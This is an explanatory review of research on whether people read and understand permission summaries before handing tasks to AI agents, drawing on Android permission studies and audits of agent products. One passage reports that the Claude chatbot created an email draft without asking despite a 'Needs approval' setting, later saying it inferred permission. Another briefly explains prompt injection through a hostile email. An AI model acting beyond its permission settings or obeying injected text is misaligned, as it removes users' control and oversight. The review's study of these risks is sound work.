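# Do people read and understand permission summaries before delegating to AI agents?

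## What is a permission summary, and when is agreement to it informed?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending email, editing files or buying things. Users usually have to give an agent access to something first, such as a mailbox, folder or payment card. Many products therefore show a permission summary, which is a short description of what the agent may do, and ask the user to agree to it before the agent starts. The practice is older than agents; phones have long listed an app's permissions at installation, on the theory that a user who dislikes the list can cancel.

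Under *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's guidance for its office agent, users remain responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf, including messages and purchases. That arrangement is fair only if the user knew what she was agreeing to when she clicked.

### Four forms of approval

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort her inbox and book a trip to a conference in Lisbon. Depending on the product, she may see four different kinds of approval request.

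A manifest is a structured list of capabilities that the developer of an app, tool or add-on declares in advance. For this errand, it might list reading, sending and deleting email, reading and changing the calendar, opening websites, and using a saved payment card. The pattern comes from Android phones. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes how it worked at the time. The developer declared the permissions in a file inside the app's package, the phone displayed them before installation, and the user accepted the whole list or cancelled. The developer doesn't know who will use the software or for what, so the manifest has to cover everything the software might ever need. Sorting an inbox doesn't require sending email, but the manifest will include sending if any user's errand might require it.

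A plan is narrower, because the agent writes it for the task in hand. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes how this works in the browser extension's older side panel. Claude drafts a plan listing the websites it will use and the approach it will take, and the user clicks "Approve plan" or "Make changes". Claude then works alone within the plan, but asks permission before visiting an unlisted site or doing something sensitive, such as downloading a file. For Lisbon, the plan might name an airline, two hotel sites and the conference page. The newer side panel no longer has a plan, and Claude may ask a clarifying question or two before it starts work.

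A standing rule is a decision the user makes in advance to allow a class of actions, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. She might let the agent archive newsletters, require it to ask before sending anything, and forbid deletion. Usually she picks from a menu, but some research prototypes accept ordinary sentences. In Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, a user can type that she grants access to her calendar for July. A language model turns the sentence into a formal permission, which she reviews and may edit before it takes effect. As rules accumulate, the user has to keep track of overlaps, because removing one permission leaves the access open if another still covers it. Standing rules don't eliminate interruptions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that an "ask" rule still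 leaves each action it covers for the user to decide later.

A per-action prompt is a request to approve one action just before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a prompt for purchases that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT on 13 November. Before the agent pays for a hotel room, for example, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. Claude in Chrome has no permission setting that lets it buy anything, so its users pay for the room themselves.

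Manifests and plans fully qualify as permission summaries. A page of standing rules contains one if the settings make clear what each choice permits. A per-action prompt isn't a summary, because it appears after work has begun and concerns a single step, but products use such prompts as the main alternative to a summary and to cover whatever the summary left open. Most products combine these forms. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a permission mode sets the baseline, and users add their own rules to pre-approve some tools and block others.

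### Tools, skills, protocols and scopes

An agent acts by calling tools, each of which performs a single operation, such as "send message" or "delete file". The tools it can call roughly determine what it can do. Anthropic divides them into read tools, which let Claude look at content, and write tools, which let it change something. Write tools carry more risk, especially when the agent also has read tools. For example, an agent that manages an inbox reads emails from strangers, and one of those emails may contain instructions written to hijack the agent. This attack, known as prompt injection, does much more damage if the agent can also send or delete messages or make payments.

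Agents often get their tools through a connector, which links the agent product to an outside service such as a mail provider. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a service describes its tools so that any compatible agent can find and call them. To set up a connector in Claude, the user reviews its description and capabilities, clicks "Connect" and signs in to the service. Anthropic warns at this point that the user is giving Claude permission to read and potentially modify their data in that service.

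The sign-in usually runs on OAuth, a standard that lets a service give an outside program access to an account without sharing the password. The service shows its own consent screen and grants access in units called scopes, which can be coarse. One Gmail scope covers both drafting and sending, so a user who grants it for drafting also permits sending. The user may see two summaries within a minute, the service's list of scopes and the agent product's list of tools, and the two may not match. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing an app's permission in ChatGPT does not revoke the access that the outside provider has already granted. The user has to disconnect the account to revoke it.

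A skill is an installable add-on of written instructions, settings and sometimes scripts that changes what an agent does. A travel skill, for example, might contain a company's rules on fares and hotels. Skills often come in bundles, so a user who clicks "install" once may be agreeing to many permissions. A Claude plugin combines skills, connectors and helper agents, and Anthropic cautions that installing one can significantly expand what Claude can do.

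The word "manifest" can refer to a file written for agents as well as to the list a user reads. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites publish a file called agent-permissions.json, modelled on robots.txt, the text file sites have used since 1994 to instruct search-engine crawlers. A website's owner might use it to forbid visiting agents to click certain buttons, limit them to ten posts an hour, or let a travel assistant check seats but not pay for them without human approval. Like robots.txt, it works only on agents whose makers choose to comply. The traveller never sees the file, though it may cause a prompt to appear on her screen. From here on, "manifest" means only the list for users.

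### What products actually show

The fullest account of current practice is Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Between April and early June 2026, they narrowed 30 papers and systems to the 21 whose permissions can differ from one user to the next. Six of the 21 let users write permissions in ordinary language, and five offer a fixed, phone-style menu ("Always", "Once", "Never"). AC4A does both, so it counts twice. Three use labels that mark data as private or public, two provide structured rules, and one accepts any code the user writes. The other five give the user no way to state a policy and instead predict the right permissions from her request and its context. She hasn't agreed to a predicted policy in any useful sense, though it may well protect her, perhaps better than she would protect herself.

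Michael and Roesner found three common aims in these proposals: requiring little effort from users, writing permissions in a formal language, and enforcing them with ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time, rather than an AI model's judgement. None of the 21 proposals achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, even though the systems are meant to give users control.

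The researchers did walkthroughs of five commercial products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. They opened fresh accounts, connected a Gmail account made for the experiment or shared a local folder, and gave each agent a task that the settings should govern, such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the task under every available setting, then revoked the permission and checked whether the revocation held.

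Most of the products relied heavily on per-action prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. Its agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without requesting approval. Cowork's warning about file deletion implied that the permission would end with the task, but an old session still had the permission when the user reopened it.

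The result most relevant to permission summaries concerns the Claude chatbot, which let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking for approval. The browser's log showed that the request carried a tag marking approval as unnecessary. When the researchers asked Claude about this, it replied that it had inferred permission from their instruction. They reproduced the behavior on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Walkthroughs of closed products can't show how often this happens, but one reproducible case is enough to show that a user can read a setting carefully and still not know what she has agreed to, because "Needs approval" did not have its ordinary meaning here.

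These products have changed a good deal since June. On 14 August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans. In this mode an automated check reviews each action in place of the user, lets it run or blocks it, and the user hears about it only if Claude cannot find a safer route. An October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) extended the default to most Claude apps. The behaviour that Michael and Roesner stumbled on now has an official description. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* sets out what each tool setting means in each mode, including a new setting, "Always ask", which is still reaching users gradually:

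| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs with no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs, unless the automated check flags it as risky | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refused | Refused | Refused |

"Needs approval" now has three meanings, and the user reliably gives approval under only one of them. "Always ask" is a more accurate label, but it covers only the tool the user sets it on, and Anthropic notes that Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking.

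OpenAI has moved towards standing rules. On 8 June, it introduced a control that lets workplace administrators choose when ChatGPT must ask before using a connected app (OpenAI, 2026). Individual users may now see a similar menu, with options including "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and, for some apps, "Allow all actions". Agent mode is no longer available, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to its successor, ChatGPT Work. By default, the successor's remote browser asks permission before visiting each new website. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a separate confirmation for steps such as a booking or a payment. For local work in Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI still recommends starting with the setting that asks for permission. In the desktop app, users must enable automatic review in the settings before they can select it,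 according to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions").

Automated review and broad standing rules both leave the user with fewer decisions to make while the agent works. More therefore depends on the settings and defaults she accepted beforehand, which she may never have looked at.

### From seeing a summary to acting on it

The psychologist Michael Wogalter proposed the Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model, which divides the path from the delivery of a warning to a person's behaviour into steps. Felt and colleagues used five of these steps to frame their Android study, and the same five apply to the user with the crowded inbox.

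1. Attention. She has to turn from what she wanted, a tidy inbox, to the summary, and stay with it long enough to read it. Habituation does its damage here: attention weakens towards something a person sees repeatedly without consequence.
2. Comprehension and memory. She has to grasp the scope of a permission and what could follow from it. Does "manage email" include deleting it?
3. Attitudes and beliefs. She has to believe that the summary reflects a real risk, and that the product will hold the agent to its terms. Someone convinced that every app asks for everything learns little from one more list.
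4. Motivation. She has to care enough to spend effort on the decision. Consent fatigue, the decline in care that sets in when requests for consent are too many, belongs mostly to this step.
5. Behaviour. She has to do something about what she has learned: refuse, edit the plan, tighten a rule.

Felt and colleagues hold that a failure at any step makes all the later ones irrelevant. A user can't understand a sentence she hasn't read, and a strong concern for privacy won't lead her to refuse a permission she didn't understand. The losses also multiply. Suppose that half of all users notice a summary, half of those understand it, and half of those would act on it. Then only one user in eight gets any protection, even though no step loses more than half of the users who reach it. Clearer wording helps only the people who were already reading. Felt and colleagues left attitudes and motivation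 aside because most of their Android users had already failed at an earlier step.

C-HIP fits agents imperfectly in one respect, because it assumes that a person acts on a warning at once. That suits a per-action prompt, but a manifest or standing rule may govern what an agent does weeks later, in a scheduled task that runs while its owner is asleep. The owner therefore has to rely on memory much more than with a per-action prompt.

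### The test of informed oversight

C-HIP starts with the warning's arrival and assumes that the warning is accurate and that the person is free to heed it. The Claude setting shows that both assumptions need checking with agents. Research ethics addresses both. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979 to guide research on human subjects, divides consent into three elements. Information means that researchers disclose what a reasonable volunteer would want to know, including the risks and the alternatives. Comprehension means that the volunteer understands this information, and the report makes researchers responsible for checking that she does, more strictly as the risk rises. Voluntariness means that she agrees without coercion or undue influence. The report also calls for researchers to tell her that she may withdraw at any time.

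The analogy has limits. A volunteer lets others use her body for their project, while a person who delegates to an agent is having her own task done, and hiring a travel agent doesn't require a consent form. A careless agent can also hurt people who never agreed to anything, such as the recipients of its emails. Still, the three elements identify failures that C-HIP would miss. A "Needs approval" setting that doesn't lead to a request for approval fails the information requirement. The old Android screen made agreement less voluntary because users had to accept every permission or go without the app. Agreement was also less voluntary for the Cowork file permission that Michael and Roesner could find no way to revoke within the app.

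Together, the two frameworks give a test for informed oversight. The person approving must have noticed what was asked, understood it, and been someone who could and would have refused what she did not want. "Noticed" is C-HIP's attention step. "Understood" covers both comprehension and information, since nobody can understand from a summary what it leaves out or gets wrong. "Could have refused" is voluntariness in practice, which requires a working control that lets her turn down one part of a request without abandoning the whole task. "Would have refused" covers attitudes, motivation and behaviour.

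That last condition is hard to observe, because a click on "Allow" looks the same whether the person weighed the request or didn't read it. Studies can address this by including requests that the person should refuse. These typically involve overreach, where the agent goes beyond its task, such as an inbox agent that asks to unsubscribe its user from her bank's security alerts. A person's catch rate is the share of unwanted actions she blocks, and her false alarm rate is the share of wanted actions she blocks. If an agent makes 50 requests, two of them unwanted, and she blocks one of those two along with 12 of the 48 wanted ones, her catch rate is 50% and her false alarm rate is 25%. Both rates are needed because someone who refuses every request has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless.

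Approval figures from real products can't show how often people catch requests they should refuse unless we also know which requests those were. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts, and takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be right, but plans may also need changing more often than single commands do, and a rejection may often be a request for a small change.

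## Did people read and understand app permission screens?

Most people didn't read and understand app permission screens, although a minority did. The best evidence comes from Android's old installation screen, the closest large-scale precedent for a permission summary that people approve before anything runs. By July 2011, users had downloaded apps from Google's store more than six billion times, and about nine in ten apps showed permission warnings during installation.

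The screen had three layers. A large heading gave a broad category, such as "Phone calls". Smaller text underneath gave the specific permission, such as "Read phone state and identity". Tapping an entry opened a box with more detail, which for some permissions explained how a malicious app could abuse them. Felt and colleagues watched people install apps and never saw anyone read the box.

### Who looked at the list

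Felt and colleagues studied Android's permission screen twice in the autumn of 2011. In September they advertised a survey inside Android apps in the US and Canada, offered a free MP3 for taking part, and collected 308 usable responses. They asked what people had looked at before their last download, and 17.5% ticked permissions, one of several options. Even among the 42 respondents classed as most concerned about privacy on a standard questionnaire, only 40.5% did.

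People tend to overstate how careful they are, so in October the team watched 25 people install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. The recruitment advert described an interview about choosing apps and named a researcher with no publications to look up. Each participant searched for a coupon app while talking through what they were doing. The researchers noted whether participants tapped or mentioned the permissions, then asked them to describe the page they had just left.

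The researchers excluded one participant who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four had looked at the permissions (17%), ten hadn't looked but knew that the page listed them (42%), and ten didn't know the list existed (42%). One of the last group said, "I don't ever pay attention. I just accept and download it."

The match between the two 17% figures is partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval for the laboratory figure runs from 5% to 37%. The ten people who had never noticed the list are more worrying, because better wording couldn't have helped them. Two of the ten knew they were agreeing to something but thought it was legal terms. Three of those who knew about the list and skipped it said they used to read it, as habituation would predict.

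These people took care in choosing apps. During the installation, 22 of the 25 read user reviews, and most gave them a lot of weight. But they didn't expect the permission list to help them choose.

### What readers understood

The survey included a short quiz. Each respondent saw three warnings, drawn at random from eleven questions, and ticked what each would allow an app to do. One warning had the heading "Services that cost you money" and, in much smaller type, the label "Directly call phone numbers". Respondents could tick more than one answer:

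| Option | Correct? | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| Place phone calls | Yes | 35.3% |
| Charge purchases to your credit card | No | 31.8% |
| See who you have made calls to | No | 16.5% |
| Send text messages | No | 12.9% |
| None of these | No | 18.8% |
| I don't know | – | 18.8% |

Almost as many people thought the app could charge their credit card as thought it could make a call. Felt and colleagues suspect that people read the large heading and skipped the label. The answers to ten of the eleven questions fit that explanation.

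Only eight (3%) of the 302 people who answered all three of their questions got them all right. This figure understates how much respondents understood, because an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. By that standard, 21% of answers were correct, and someone with a steady 21% chance on each question would get three in a row less than 1% of the time. But 53% of answers included at least one right option. In one question, the app could read both the texts a user had sent and those she had received. None of the 54 respondents ticked exactly those two boxes, though some probably ticked one and moved on.

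The laboratory interviews avoid this problem. Participants opened the permissions of an app they already used and explained each one in their own words. On average, 39% of a participant's explanations were fully correct. A quarter of the time, people read a permission aloud and then couldn't describe it at all. Another 29% of descriptions were too broad, nearly always because of the heading above the permission. One man saw the permission to read his contacts under the heading "Personal information" and concluded that the app could get his passwords.

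The researchers then asked whether the app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge. Nine of the 25 participants answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Four had apps with this permission, and three of those four said the app couldn't send texts. A few minutes earlier, one of those three had asked what the permission meant and had repeated the explanation correctly.

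The opposite mistake was more common. Eleven of the 21 people whose apps lacked the permission thought the app could send texts, usually because they assumed another permission on the list covered it. One reasoned that an app with network access could presumably send messages. Another, who had done a little Android development, understood the words but didn't know whether texting had its own permission. Android had 134 permissions at the time, and Felt and colleagues point out that users can't tell what a list leaves out unless they know what else could have been on it.

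Kelley and colleagues interviewed twenty Android users at about the same time as the Felt study, and independently of it. The users tried to work out why a developer would want a particular permission, even when they had misunderstood what it did. Twenty interviews can't show how common this habit is, but they do suggest that some people tried hard to make sense of a screen that gave them too little information.

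### Who acted on it

In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had ever decided against an app because of its permissions. That figure is probably too high, because the question came straight after the quiz and listed the "yes" options first. When the researchers pressed the 25 laboratory participants for details, five could describe such a case.

Refusing an app didn't require understanding the list. Two of those five explained permissions very badly, and one of the two couldn't describe a single permission correctly. Five of the 25 participants knew about the list and could explain at least 70% of what it contained. Two of them had cancelled an installation because of it, and the other three may never have come across an app they wanted to refuse. So two people out of 25 had noticed the permissions, understood them and acted on them. Felt and colleagues hoped that such a minority could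 protect other users by writing reviews.

### Why phones began to ask later

Android's designers asked for permissions at installation because they feared that people who saw too many dialogs would start saying OK to all of them. But users were already dismissing the installation screen, which also appeared before they had seen the app do anything. A request for location makes more sense just after the user taps "Find a shop near me". Asking at the time of use also lets users refuse one permission and keep the app.

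Felt and colleagues had advised against this last change until people understood permissions better, because they thought individual choices would add complexity without adding control. The platforms went ahead anyway. Apple has used requests at the time of use since iOS 6 in 2012, and Android switched with version 6.0 in 2015, according to Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*

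Shortly before Android began asking for permissions while apps were running, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured when apps used their permissions. They lent 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million uses of permissions, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In three quarters of these cases the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off.

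At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of moments when an app had used one of twelve sensitive permissions. They said they would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests, or 35%. They objected to 29% of requests from apps that were visible at the time and 43% of requests from apps that weren't. Their most common reason was that the request had nothing to do with the app's purpose.

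Some participants judged the same app using the same permission more than once. Their first answer matched their later ones only 51.3% of the time, which is about what chance would produce. If people blocked 35% of requests, two unrelated answers would agree roughly 54% of the time. When Wijesekera and colleagues compared only cases where the app was equally visible, agreement rose to 83.5%. A user's decision about an app she was looking at therefore predicted her later decisions in the same situation fairly well, but it was much less useful for predicting what she wanted when the app was out of sight.

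These refusals were hypothetical and came from a small group. Blocking a request in the exit survey had no consequences, and some of the requests that people thought irrelevant may have been necessary. But the logged request counts don't depend on anyone's judgement. Apps requested the twelve sensitive permissions 213 times an hour for the average participant, which is too often to ask the user every time. Apple and Google both settled on asking once, at first use, although this applies the first answer to later situations where the user might have answered differently.

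### What people do when the phone asks

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) reports on 157 Android users in the US who kept a research app on their own phones for six weeks. The app asked for their reasons just after they granted or denied a permission. Participants granted 84% of requests.

A much larger study found nearly the same rate. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 people in ten countries and territories for 30 days each. They denied 16.7% of about 36,000 requests. The rate varied widely by place, from 12% in the US to 33% in Hong Kong.

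People gave mostly sensible reasons for their choices. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the top reason for granting a permission was wanting a feature that needed it (37% of grants), followed by believing the app wouldn't work otherwise and trusting the developer. The top reason for denying one was that the user could grant it later (27% of denials). Others said they didn't use the feature, or that the app shouldn't need the permission. Few chose "I wanted the permission screen to go away", though people may be reluctant to admit it.

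Participants denied 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected, compared with 12.2% of those they had. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the type of permission and for differences between people and between apps. Participants still granted nearly three quarters of the unexpected requests.

The same study gives the best evidence for requesting permissions when an app needs them rather than at installation. When participants installed an app, the researchers asked them which permissions it would need. Depending on the permission, participants correctly anticipated a request in only 7% to 20% of cases, and they usually erred by expecting permissions that the app never requested. When a request appeared, they said they had expected it 72% of the time. Some of this may be hindsight, since the researchers asked just after participants had decided on the request. But a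 quarter of the requests for which the researchers had both answers went from unexpected at installation to expected at the time of use, so people seem to learn what an app needs by using it.

People also refused requests less often when developers explained them, denying 7.1% of requests with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. This is good for users only if the explanations are true, and Cao and colleagues didn't assess their quality. They cite Liu and colleagues, who analyzed about 83,000 Android apps and found that a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect.

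People sometimes granted permissions with misgivings. In the 2017 study, participants were comfortable with 90% of their grants immediately afterwards. At the end of the six weeks, Bonné and colleagues asked about permissions that apps on each person's phone already had, including some granted before the study began. They described the data in concrete terms, such as "pictures" instead of "storage", and didn't mention that the app already had access. Participants were not at all comfortable in 29% of cases. The two questions covered different sets of permissions, so the gap doesn't measure regret. But in the larger study, people would have preferred to make a quarter of the grants temporary.

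None of these studies gives a catch rate, because nobody recorded which requests people should have refused. A low denial rate may reflect good judgement. In the larger study, about 29% of the participants who described themselves as privacy-sensitive rarely denied anything, and this group tended to have more accurate expectations of what apps would request. The 16% of requests that people deny isn't comparable with the 35% that Wijesekera's participants wanted to block, because more than half of the requests those participants objected to came from apps they couldn't see, while a prompt at first use usually concerns an app that the user has just opened. The two figures therefore don't show that half of all unwanted requests get through.

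### Understanding since the switch

A prompt that covers the screen forces the user to tap something, so she can't overlook it as ten of the 24 laboratory participants overlooked the old list, but she may still not understand it. Shen and colleagues showed survey respondents real permission dialogs from Android and iOS and asked what an app could do once it had the permission. Only 6.1% correctly identified everything that the permissions covered. That is slightly higher than the score on the 2011 quiz, but the tests differed, so it isn't evidence of progress.

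Part of the trouble is that the newer dialogs are shorter and cover whole groups of permissions. On Android 9, a dialog asked whether to let Snapchat "make and manage phone calls". Agreeing also let the app read the phone's unique identifying number, which the dialog didn't mention. The change of system also confused people, because apps built for older versions of Android could still obtain all their permissions at installation. Of the 4,636 phones in the study, 61.8% had at least one such app. When the researchers showed 180 Android users the installation notice for such an app, 38.3% wrongly expected the app to ask again later.

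Many users can't tell whether a request is justified, either. In 2022 Koenig and co-authors surveyed a representative sample of 400 people in the UK, who were unsure of the need for roughly half of the requests they saw. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) combined interviews with 19 developers and a survey of 309 phone users. Some of the developers had requested several permissions because they were confused about what each one covered, or because somebody else's code required them. Most of the phone users still saw the decision to grant a permission as their own responsibility.

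Studies that recruit through online adverts or research panels may overstate how well the wider public understands these screens. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) studied people with low literacy, who are targeted by predatory loan, gambling and trading apps, and found that 85% of participants didn't understand basic app permissions.

People also struggled to understand permission screens on a newer kind of device, the augmented reality headset. *User Comprehension and Comfort with Eye-Tracking and Hand-Tracking Permissions in Augmented Reality* (Cheng, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested 280 people who had never used the headsets it covered. Each saw screenshots of the permission screens from Microsoft's HoloLens 2, Meta's Quest Pro or Apple's Vision Pro, then answered true-or-false questions, with "I don't know" as a third option. They got 43.3% right. They did better on questions about what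 the sensors were useful for (53% for eye tracking and 58% for hand tracking) than on questions about privacy (32% for eye tracking and 30% for hand tracking).

Participants both overestimated and underestimated what could happen to their eye-tracking data. None of the three headsets gives apps the raw images of a user's eyes, but 26% to 47% of participants, depending on the headset, thought an app could keep them. Meta did store processed eye-tracking data on its servers, but only 24% of those who saw its screens knew that the system could send such data elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues found that people who felt better informed about the privacy risks tended to feel more comfortable using the device (a correlation of 0.6). Since so few privacy answers were correct, a screen could evidently make people comfortable without informing them.

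### Consent screens for online accounts

When an outside app requested a user's personal data, Facebook showed an early version of the consent screens that now give agents access to online accounts. King and colleagues built a survey as a Facebook app, so respondents had to pass through this screen first, and then asked whether they had noticed it. According to Felt and colleagues, only a minority said yes. About half could answer each of several basic questions about the platform, such as whether Facebook had made the apps.

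This is weak evidence about consent screens in general, because the participants knew that a privacy researcher had created the app and had less reason than usual to check what it requested. Their trust may have been reasonable, but the low score on who makes the apps suggests that many people wouldn't know whom they were trusting in other cases.

### From apps to agents

A user who connects an agent to her email can easily make the same mistakes as Android users. A broad label such as "Manage email" leaves her guessing what it covers, as "Services that cost you money" did for them. She will also have trouble working out what the agent can't do. Android users who assumed that one permission included another often overestimated what an app could do. But Gmail has a combined scope for drafting and sending, so a user who assumed that permission to draft included permission to send would be right.

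The findings on visibility probably apply to AI agents too. Someone who approves access while watching an agent sort her inbox may feel differently when the agent uses the same access for a scheduled task while she isn't watching.

Phone users had one good way to judge a permission request, which was to ask whether the app needed it. This was often easy to answer because most apps do only a few things. A solitaire game, for example, has no obvious use for text messages. The test works less well for a general-purpose agent, because almost any permission it lists could be needed for some task. It becomes useful again when the request concerns a particular task. A user doesn't need to understand the agent's software to see that booking a hotel in Lisbon doesn't require access to her medical records.

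The bigger difference is what the user approves. An app permission covers a resource, such as the contact list, and Felt and colleagues could mark their quiz because each permission had a fixed meaning. Permission to send email also has a fixed meaning, but it lets the agent choose the recipients, wording and timing later, partly in response to messages that haven't arrived yet. A user could answer every quiz question about that permission correctly without knowing whether the agent will email her boss.

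The phone studies contain little about permissions to take actions, because apps mostly used their permissions to read data. In the logs from Wijesekera's 36 participants, apps made a daily average of nearly 11,000 location requests and about eight requests to send a text message per person.

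## Why does attention fade when the same request returns?

Three of the people Felt and colleagues watched installing apps in 2011 said they used to read the permission list but had stopped. There are two good explanations. One is habituation, which is involuntary. The other is that people notice that reading rarely makes a difference and decide to spend their time on something else.

Habituation and a decision not to read can look the same from outside, since both end in a quick click on "Allow". A habituated user may care a great deal about bad requests and still miss one, so a more noticeable screen could help her, but it won't do much for a user who has decided that reading isn't worth it.

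### Habituation in a brain scanner

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure people's brain activity as they repeatedly saw the same security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure, then kept falling. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time they appear.

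A single session can't show whether attention recovers after a rest, so Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, scanned 15 young adults at the same time each day for five days. Each participant saw 260 images a day, for three seconds each. These included forty warnings, each shown four times a day. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, and the other twenty changed appearance each time, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The rest were ordinary software screens, including twenty new ones each day, which let the researchers separate the effect of repetition from general tiredness. Participants rated how serious each warning was, so they had a reason to look at it.

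Eye tracking showed that fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, fell from an average of 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. People's first look at a warning each day had 0.37 more fixations than their last look the day before, so some attention returned overnight. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), a fuller account of the same experiment, estimates that each repetition within a day reduced fixations by about 0.25. By the fourth showing, the count would be about 0.75 lower, and a night's rest would restore roughly half of that. The scans also showed recovery on most mornings, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

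Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The same paper estimates that fixations fell about a third more slowly within a day for the changing warnings than for the fixed ones, and about a fifth more slowly across the week. Four variations were enough for this effect, even though participants saw each one many times. Attention to the changing warnings didn't recover any better overnight than attention to the fixed ones.

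Participants lay in a scanner with nothing at stake and saw 160 security warnings in a quarter of an hour, far more than anyone would see at a desk. The experiment also measured attention rather than decisions, and a person might glance at a familiar warning, recognise it and correctly turn back.

### Three weeks of installing apps

To find out whether people's decisions got worse too, Vance and Jenkins's team built an Android app store and told students that somebody else ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, each student had to install three of ten apps and rank them. The store listed each app's permissions before installation.

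The students had to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Before starting, they had to pass a quiz on these four permissions, and they were warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Because everyone knew which requests to refuse, the study can measure how often they caught dangerous apps, and low comprehension is unlikely to explain the failures.

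The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five permission lists per weekday on average. The list always looked the same for 55 of them and changed in appearance every time for the other 47. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the unchanging list rejected 55% of them, and the group with the changing list rejected 76%.

A break helped here too. Students had about twice the odds of rejecting a risky app when they saw the warning after a day or more away, although this estimate is imprecise.

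None of the apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the students who saw changing warnings kept rejecting most of the risky apps. That is a good reply about the 21-point gap between the groups, because a new colour or animation contains no information about risk. It doesn't explain why the catch rate also fell by 11 points with the changing design. That drop could reflect habituation, what the students reasonably learned from three weeks of harmless apps, or both.

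The experiment kept the forbidden permissions constant, but an agent's requests may look much the same while their content changes. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested a similar case by showing people a dialog many times in quick succession and then changing its message. Only 14% of participants noticed the change immediately, according to Vance and colleagues. In a later experiment, showing the dialog more often reduced the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

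### Habituation to things people have never seen

People can also be habituated to a warning before they first see it, if it looks like something they see all the time. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this online with 600 people, who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and drawings. They had ten seconds per picture and believed that mistakes would reduce their bonus. After each picture, a small notice reported their score, and they had to click "continue".

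A different message then replaced the score notice, after the first picture for half of the participants, before any score notices, and after the fifteenth for the other half. Most participants saw one of four imitation Firefox messages. The one most like the score notice was a website's request for the user's location. About 25% of people agreed to this request when it came first, compared with about 46% of those who had already dismissed 14 score notices. Acceptance of a request to install a browser add-on, which also resembled the score notice, rose from about 25% to 39%, though that result was only just significant. Acceptance did not increase for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet containing macros.

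The remaining participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. They responded to it about as quickly after fifteen pictures as after one, which suggests tiredness wasn't the cause. Vance and colleagues acknowledge other possibilities, such as participants getting absorbed in the sorting task or learning where to click. The messages also differed in more than appearance, since saving an unexpected program probably seemed stranger than sharing a location.

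A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another fMRI study. It finds that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings, and that making the warnings look different or require a different response reduces the problem. It also argues that this can happen even to people who can tell a warning from a notification when they think about it.

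Consistent design therefore has a drawback for agents. If a request to delete a folder appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as a request to open one, a user may already be in the habit of clicking approve when the first deletion request appears.

### When it makes sense not to read

Even a perfectly attentive user might not read everything. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, Cormac Herley (2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a reasonable economic choice. Following the advice takes everyone a little time every day, while the harm it might prevent falls on few people. He calculated that if users spent even one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), the time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from phishing.

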